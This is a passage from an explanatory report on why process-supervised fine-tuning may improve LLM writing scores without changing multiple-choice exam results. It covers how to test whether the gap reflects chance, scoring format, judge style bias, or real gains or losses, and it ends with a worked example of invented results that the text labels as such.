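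The process reward applies to each passage where the model claims to have found a problem. The passage gets +1 if the problem is real, the proposed change suits the task and the final answer makes that change. Otherwise it gets −1. This reward doesn't count when the final answer loses to the reference, so the model isn't rewarded for good reflections that lead to a bad essay.

The model scored 80.71 on WritingBench, a set of varied writing tasks, after the examples. It reached 82.22 with rewards for the answer alone and 83.80 when the process reward was included. The process reward also made the reasoning about 20% shorter and raised the reflections' score from 0.660 to 0.805 on a scale based on the same three conditions as the reward. This is good evidence that the model learned to meet the reward's conditions, and the smaller rise in the writing score suggests that doing so helped the reader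 somewhat.

### Studies that report both kinds of test

Testing whether better writing comes with a change in exam scores requires running both tests on the same models. Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *LongDPO*, using two models already fine-tuned for long texts. At each of up to four stages of an answer, the model wrote four possible continuations, and Llama 3.1 70B rated them on seven principles. Each training pair matched the best-rated continuation that didn't contradict the facts so far with another chosen at random. If the best one was still poor, the rating model criticised it and the writing model tried again.

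The training then raised the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one, given the same opening. Ping and colleagues compared this with the ordinary form of the method, a kind of outcome supervision that learns from pairs of complete answers.

The table gives results from Ping and colleagues and from *R2-Write*. Ping and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the writing and MMLU as the exam. *R2-Write* used the harder MMLU-Pro, so scores are comparable only within a study. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and these figures are from its multiple-choice form.

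| Study and model | Training | Writing | Exam | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Starting model | 85.10 | 63.24 | 38.43 |
| | Pairs of whole answers | 85.66 | 63.30 | 38.17 |
| | Pairs of steps | 88.28 | 63.67 | 40.76 |
| Ping and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Starting model | 85.08 | 74.16 | 45.29 |
| | Pairs of whole answers | 85.07 | 63.67 | 39.29 |
| | Pairs of steps | 88.54 | 74.25 | 44.92 |
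| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reasoning examples | 78.82 | 59.62 | – |
| | The same, then answer rewards | 80.22 | 58.28 | – |
| | Examples with revision | 80.71 | 60.42 | – |
| | The same, then answer and process rewards | 83.80 | 59.22 | – |

In Ping and colleagues' experiments, training on steps raised both writing scores by more than 3 points but changed MMLU by less than half a point. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the training had no effect. TruthfulQA scores rose by 2.3 points for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen, so they showed no consistent effect either.

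GPT-4o's grades could reflect its own preferences, but three students also preferred the new answers to the starting models' answers. They chose the new answers as more consistent 61.7% of the time and the starting models' answers 21.6% of the time. For informativeness, the figures were 61.7% and 31.6%. The students did not compare answers from training on steps with answers from training on whole answers, so their choices don't show that training on steps caused the improvement.

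The most striking number in the table, Qwen's 10-point fall on MMLU after training on whole answers, may be a mistake. The score of 63.67 is identical to Llama's after training on steps, and the same Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, hardly changed. Its TruthfulQA score did fall by 6 points, so some damage is possible, but the MMLU result is poor evidence that outcome supervision makes models forget.

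In *R2-Write*, the reward stage produced the same kind of split as between A and B. The model with revision examples and a process reward gained 3.1 points on writing and lost 1.2 on MMLU-Pro. The model with ordinary examples, which was rewarded only for its answers, gained 1.4 points on writing and lost 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. The small decline on the exam therefore seems to come with reward training on writing in general. A version with revision examples and answer rewards alone would show whether the process reward contributes to the loss, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues give no MMLU-Pro score for it.

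Other studies report no multiple-choice results. Xu and colleagues tested only long-form writing, and the checklist study used only open-ended benchmarks, so their models' multiple-choice scores may have risen or fallen without anyone noticing. Neither study in the table includes ARC-Challenge among its main results.

### Why ARC-Challenge may not move

The credit-assignment formulas suggest one reason. If an answer has only one segment, there are no other paragraphs, so $R_{-t}$ is zero and the two formulas are the same. A single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question has only one segment, so a model can't use any skill it gained from learning which paragraph was at fault.

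Letter scoring also prevents a model that has learned to solve problems step by step from writing out those steps before it answers. If the training improved only the written steps, the score should stay about the same.

Letting the model write first would help only on questions where written reasoning makes a difference. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that it helps most with mathematics and logic. Later tests agree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off:

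| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (long texts) | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Reasoning raised the model's score on the hardest mathematics more than threefold but barely improved its writing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think this is because the model mostly planned its texts and seldom checked them. Their training was meant to change that pattern.

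Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, made a similar comparison on the multiple-choice entrance exam for American law schools. Over 1,037 questions, reasoning improved the scores of two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, by 3.8 and 3.9 points on logical reasoning and by 2.7 and 0.2 points on reading comprehension. All the scores were above 93% even without reasoning, so none had much room to rise.

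ARC-Challenge falls between these cases. Calculating the resistance of an aircraft's navigation unit is a small mathematics problem, and the mineral question requires combining two facts. Many other questions depend on knowing one fact. Written reasoning could help with some of those, since Calderon and colleagues found that it lets models recall facts they couldn't produce directly. But the gain is likely to be much smaller on a school science exam than on competition mathematics, and a model that already gets most of the questions right can improve only a little.

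The content of the rewards matters too. Training in the style of Lightman and colleagues rewards correct reasoning, which an exam can measure if it gives the model room to work through the problem. The section rewards that Xu and colleagues used favour relevance and smooth transitions. A model could become excellent at both and still get factual questions wrong, such as whether you can judge a mineral's hardness by looking at it.

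### Exams that did improve

Supervising the reasoning can raise multiple-choice scores when the model writes before it answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 responses to each training question. They scored the reasoning in each response for the model's confidence, relevance to the question and final answer, and coherence. The model then learned to prefer the response with the best reasoning to the one with the worst, whether or not their answers were correct. This method scores the reasoning as a whole, which makes it a looser form of process supervision than labelling every step.

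For comparison, they trained other copies on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, or on pairs chosen at random. The results below include MMLU-Pro and QASC, a set of school science questions that resembles ARC more closely than the other exams in these studies do.

| Training pairs | MMLU-Pro (%) | QASC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.9 | 84.4 |
| Random | 45.3 | 84.0 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 46.4 | 84.2 |
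| Best and worst reasoning | 48.7 | 87.2 |

Supervising the reasoning gave the best score on both tests. It raised the MMLU-Pro score by 6.8 points, but training on random pairs, which carry no information about quality, produced half that gain. The training included some imitation of the model's own responses, which may have taught it to handle the required layout of reasoning followed by an answer. Each score comes from at most 1,000 questions, so the 2.3-point lead over training on correct answers could be partly luck.

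The QASC result is more interesting for A and B because neither random pairs nor correct answers improved the score, but supervising the reasoning added nearly 3 points. The effect was smaller in stronger models, with Qwen3-8B going from 94.1% to 94.2%. The training method also mattered. When Wang, Su and colleagues used rewards on newly written responses instead of fixed pairs, Llama reached only 43.2% on MMLU-Pro with supervision of the reasoning alone, but 47.8% when they also rewarded correct answers.

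Ku's paper includes a small trial of step-based selection on the law school exam. He trained a process reward model on 209 questions with official explanations of why each option is right or wrong. Reasoning earned credit for judging each of the five options correctly, and more for giving the same underlying reason as the official explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model then answered 77 new questions five times each, and the reward model selected the response with the most rigorous reasoning.

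| How the answer was chosen | Logical reasoning (%) | Reading comprehension (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 52.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Majority vote of five | 50.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Process reward model | 62.0 | 66.7 | 63.6 |

The reward model's whole advantage over the majority vote came from logical reasoning, as one would expect if better steps matter most there. On some questions, it picked out one or two careful responses when most of the five had made the same mistake. But the trial was very small. The reward model got nine questions right that the majority vote got wrong and, judging by the overall scores, got three wrong that the majority vote got right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

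Both studies let the model reason in writing and then scored its final choice. Model B might have improved in the same way and still get 79% on ARC-Challenge if the evaluator looks only at the probabilities of the four answer letters.

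## How can one tell which explanation holds in a given case?

Five explanations could account for the split between A and B: chance, the scoring of the exam, a judge that rewards style, a real gain that the exam doesn't test, and a real loss of knowledge. A developer can tell them apart with a series of checks, starting with chance, because that check needs only the results the developer already has.

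### Could the gaps be chance?

The 100 prompts are a sample of what users might ask, and another 100 would give a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this kind of uncertainty. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, and the 95% confidence interval are

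$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p\pm1.96\times SE$$

The standard error on B's 58% is 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. This interval includes 50%, so the judge may have no real preference.

This doesn't show that the models are equal, since 100 prompts may be too few to reveal a difference. The number needed is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

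Here δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of a single result. The z values of 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference. Detecting a true win rate of 58% takes roughly 300 prompts, since δ is 0.08 and σ² is about 0.25. With 100 prompts, the power is only about one in three.

On ARC-Challenge, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard errors combine as

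$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

This gives an interval of about ±3.2 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance.

That interval is wider than necessary because A and B answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired analysis takes account of this by looking only at the questions on which the models differ. If $q_A$ is the share that only A got right and $q_B$ is the share that only B got right, the standard error is

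$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{q_A+q_B-(q_A-q_B)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the models differ on 118 questions, about 10% of the exam, with A alone right on 65 and B alone right on 53. The interval narrows to about ±1.8 points, so B's true change lies between a loss of 2.8 points and a gain of 0.8. Chance could still explain the gap. If the models had differed on only 28 questions, with A right on 20 and B on 8, the gap would still be 12 questions, but equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 4% of the time.

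The paired analysis requires no new model runs if the developer saved the answer to each question, but small effects are still hard to detect. With 10% disagreement, detecting a true one-point loss 80% of the time would take about 7,800 questions, roughly as many as in the whole ARC collection.

A developer who wants to show that B's score has not changed needs to set limits in advance, based on how large a change would matter. The scores are *equivalent* if the whole interval falls within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this approach. The interval from −2.8 to +0.8 would pass with limits of ±3 points but not ±2.

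### Variation that more questions won't remove

These formulas account for chance variation in which questions the exam contains. Scores also vary with the answers a model happens to write, the wording of the prompt, the choice of judge and the training run.

A model that writes its answers can respond to the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from differences between questions:

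$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[E_\epsilon[A]\big]+E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

A model's scores vary because some questions are harder than others and because random choices in writing produce different answers to the same question. Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces only the second source of variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the models' scores question by question lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

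Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, to remove the variation. At the lowest setting, a model that had a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between questions. The total variance is then no lower than with one random answer per question, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

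Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in consistency. One might always get the same 80% of questions right, while the other has an 80% chance of getting each question right. If each answers every question four times, the first will get 80% of them right all four times, and the second only about 41%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. If c of the n answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

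$$\text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{n}{4}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its accuracy on that question is 83%, but the chance that four attempts drawn at random from those six are all correct is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, although about 4 points of that larger gap came from refusals to answer. Much of the widening is arithmetic, since a 99% success rate per attempt gives only an 85% chance of getting all 16 right. But across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that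 a model got right on only some attempts.

To apply the method to ARC, a developer could reword each question three ways and collect six answers to each of the four versions, which takes 24 answers per question instead of one. The versions of one question aren't independent, so the uncertainty calculation should treat them as a group. The percentages don't carry over to ARC, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and about three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image.

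For the preference test, the choice of judge is a larger problem. A judge's bias affects every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't average it out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches with five versions of the instructions, and treated the average over all the combinations as the true value. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one version contained that average only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 matches, because adding data narrows the interval but leaves it centered on a slightly wrong number.

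Messing found that prompt wording had less effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. That range is wider than the gap between A and B, but if both models get the same wording, much of the effect should cancel out when they are compared.

Picking the best of several versions can also inflate a win rate. Suppose a developer trains five versions that are all as good as A, tests each against A on 100 prompts and keeps the one with the highest win rate. If their errors are independent, the winner's win rate will average about 56% through luck alone. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, when one judge with one set of instructions does the scoring, reporting only the best of 27 equally good versions would add an average of 56 Elo points, which equals B's whole lead. Testing the chosen version on new prompts removes this error.

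Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes these random choices. Such pairs showed statistically significant differences more often than the test's nominal error rate on Natural Questions, but less often on HellaSwag. A gap between A and B could therefore be real for these two models but not caused by process supervision. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds, which is probably the most expensive check.

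A null test, in which the developer runs the whole comparison on two sets of answers from the same model, takes much less work. If one set clearly wins, something is wrong with the procedure.

### What benchmark papers tend to leave out

In a review of benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues found that few use even basic statistics to compare models. Although 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they meant to test, almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. The review covers six leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its coding was also only moderately reliable, with agreement of 0.52 on the 46 papers that two people coded, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

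Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability
- measure only that ability
- choose representative questions
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for questions leaking into training data
- compare models with statistical methods
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Two of these are especially useful for comparing A and B. The first, measuring only the intended ability, includes checking how much the answer format affects the score. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. The second, error analysis, means reading the wrong answers to see what caused them. For B, the 65 questions that only A got right are a good place to start. Reading them for an hour might show that many are about minerals, or that B gave most of its probability to words that aren't answer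 letters.

### Rescoring the exam

The developer can score the same exam in three ways: by each option separately, by answer letter, and by written answer, using the chat template and allowing enough output length for B to finish. If B trails by a similar margin each time, the scoring method is probably not the cause, and a loss of knowledge becomes more likely. If B trails when scored by letter but leads when it writes its answers, letter scoring understates what B can do.

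Written answers take the most work because the model has to generate text and somebody should read a sample of the extracted answers. This check also lets a developer who sees three results report the one that favours B, so it's better to choose the main procedure beforehand.

Miller suggests a more sensitive form of letter scoring that credits a model with the probability it assigns to the correct letter. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the score falls too, even if the letter is still the model's top choice. But fine-tuning can change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge, as it did for GPT-4, so a lower score isn't proof of forgetting.

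The next check is to ask the questions without options and have another model match the answers to the key. If B falls well behind A, it has probably lost facts or has more trouble retrieving them. If B leads, its ability to recognize the right option was a poor guide to the answers it can produce. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice.

Some multiple-choice questions don't work well without their options. Borchmann estimates that about 31% of the Challenge Set is hard to answer without seeing the other options, and dropping those questions would leave roughly 800. Matching a response to a reference answer also works badly when a question has many different right answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a network that contains a loop, where finding a loop in the answer is easier than deciding whether the answer is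 equivalent to a reference network.

### Other judges and human experts

The developer can repeat the preference test with other judges and instructions to see whether B's win rate depends on one judge's preferences. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses five judge models and six conditions, which gives 30 judgments per item. The standard instructions ask for the better response. A strict version tells the judge to reject any response with a material error, and an "evidence-first" version tells it to check factual support before choosing. If B wins under the standard instructions but loses under the strict ones, its answers are probably more appealing but less accurate.

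Using several judges multiplies the cost but improves the results. In Messing's data, averaging over judges and instructions raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5. When the judges compared two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as one toward bullet points.

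Human experts, such as science teachers, could reveal a shared bias, but they are expensive and inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on human grading. In one study of computing courses, 28 graders using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement with each other and were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In a British clinical examination, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Several teachers should therefore judge each pair of answers and see some pairs twice.

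LLM judges and people can agree on which option is better but disagree about how much better it is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares ratings of code before and after a language model tidied it. An LLM judge and a human rater each preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. With only one human rater, we can't tell which of them was wrong. If an LLM judge prefers B 70% of the time and teachers prefer it 53% of the time, they agree that B is better, but the improvement may be too small for readers to notice.

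### Putting both answers into one style

Regression can estimate how much style contributes to a win rate, but an experiment is more direct. Another model rewrites both answers as plain paragraphs without changing their content, and the judge compares the new versions. If B's win rate drops from 58% to about 50%, most of its extra votes were probably due to style. If it stays near 58%, content is the better explanation.

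*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses this method to study why judges favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" or humorous style. The judges' preference for their own answers shrank but didn't disappear, so content may have contributed to it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a tighter control for short answers. GPT-4.1 places two different answers inside otherwise identical text, and the surrounding text is then checked for differences. This would be hard to do with a six-paragraph explanation, because its content can't easily be separated from its wording.

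A rewriting model may also change things it was supposed to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels if one overlooked the corrections.

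Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. For a review y that starts with a vowel, the estimated effect of the vowel is

$$\delta=R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is the version rewritten to begin with a consonant, and the outer Re(…, 1) rewrites that version to begin with a vowel again. Rewriting has now corrected the errors in both texts being compared. In the example both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

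The method costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews. It assumes that the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and that the reward model adds their effect to that of the feature under study. With this method, Reber and colleagues found that several reward models favored long answers much less than a plain comparison suggested.

For A and B, the same principle means rewriting both answers, so that the judge never compares an original with a rewrite. The rewriter may still make more unwanted changes to one answer than to the other. B's longer answers give it more to cut, and it might correct a false sentence in one answer or supply a missing step in the other. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

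A 50% win rate after rewriting could also mean that the judge can't recognise better content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 600 scientific ideas, each in 15 versions. Some versions changed only the style, while others removed content, added flaws or added useful detail. The judges gave the version with stronger content a higher score only 50.4% of the time. When the weaker version was also presented more persuasively, the figure was 55.4%. Ties counted as failures, so 50% isn't exactly chance level here, but the results are still poor.

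Ji and colleagues point out that a judge could seem unaffected by style because it gives everything nearly the same score. The developer can check for this by including some pairs that are identical except for a planted error. If the judge catches most of the errors but still splits its votes evenly between A and B, then A and B are probably about equally accurate.

### Checking the long answers claim by claim

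The most direct way to check whether B's answers contain better science is to break both models' answers into separate claims and check each one. Suppose B writes that luster is the way a mineral reflects light, that you can see luster without tools, that hardness is resistance to scratching, and that you can judge hardness from colour. Only the last claim is false, so B scores 75%.

A model could get 100% accuracy by making one safe claim, so the checker also needs a list of the points a good explanation should include, written before anyone sees the answers. If B makes more false claims than A, especially in one subject, it may have lost knowledge of that subject. If B is as accurate as A and covers more of the listed points, its extra votes have at least some basis in content.

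Checking claims by hand is slow. A hundred prompts with two answers of ten claims each produce 2,000 claims, which take about 33 hours to check at a minute per claim. A language model with a reference text could do a first pass. It should be more reliable than a judge without a reference text, for the same reason that answer matching is, but a person would still need to check a sample. The count also gives trivial and essential claims equal weight, and it doesn't measure whether an answer's explanation is coherent.

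The 2,000 claims are also not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that misunderstands a question may make several related mistakes in its answer. Miller gives a standard error for such clusters:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of claim i in answer c, and $\bar s$ is the average over all n claims. The added term is positive when claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The effect can be large. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

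### Reading one set of results

Suppose the developer runs these checks and gets the following invented results. The preference tests use new prompts and the majority verdict of three LLM judges, except where science teachers are the judges.

| Check | A | B | B minus A, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, letter scoring | 80% | 79% | −1 (−2.8 to +0.8) |
| Exam, separate options | 61% | 60.5% | −0.5 (−2.6 to +1.6) |
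| Exam, written answers | 84% | 87% | +3 (+1.2 to +4.8) |
| 800 questions without options | 61% | 65% | +4 (+1.2 to +6.8) |
| True claims in long answers | 93% | 93% | 0 (−2 to +2) |
| Listed points covered | 62% | 70% | +8 (+3 to +13) |

| Preference test | B's win rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Three LLM judges, 400 prompts | 57% (52% to 62%) |
| Science teachers, 200 prompts | 56% (49% to 63%) |
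| Three LLM judges, both answers in one style | 54% (49% to 59%) |

The LLM judges' preference for B is unlikely to be chance, since it held up on 400 new prompts, but B's original one-point deficit on the exam could well be chance. B leads when the models write out their answers, both with and without options. Letter scoring therefore hid a real gain, probably because it didn't let B work through the question.

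The style check is inconclusive. B's win rate fell by three points after the rewriting, and the interval now includes 50%, so B may or may not have won some votes because of its layout. The claim check is more informative, since it found that B's explanations cover more of the necessary points than A's and are about as accurate. B has therefore improved in content as well as presentation.

The checks show little sign that B lost knowledge, but they don't exclude it. In the two exam formats where B led, it could write before answering, which may have helped it find facts it can no longer recall directly. Under letter scoring, a loss of up to 2.8 points remains possible. Because the tables contain nine results, one could look significant by chance, so the developer should give more weight to findings that agree with each other, such as B's leads on written answers and on questions without options.

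The same starting scores could have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose B had fallen 4 points behind on the questions without options, its false claims had clustered in geology, and its win rate had dropped to 50% once both models' answers were in the same style. The developer would then have good reason to think B had lost some scientific knowledge and voters had preferred its answers for their layout.
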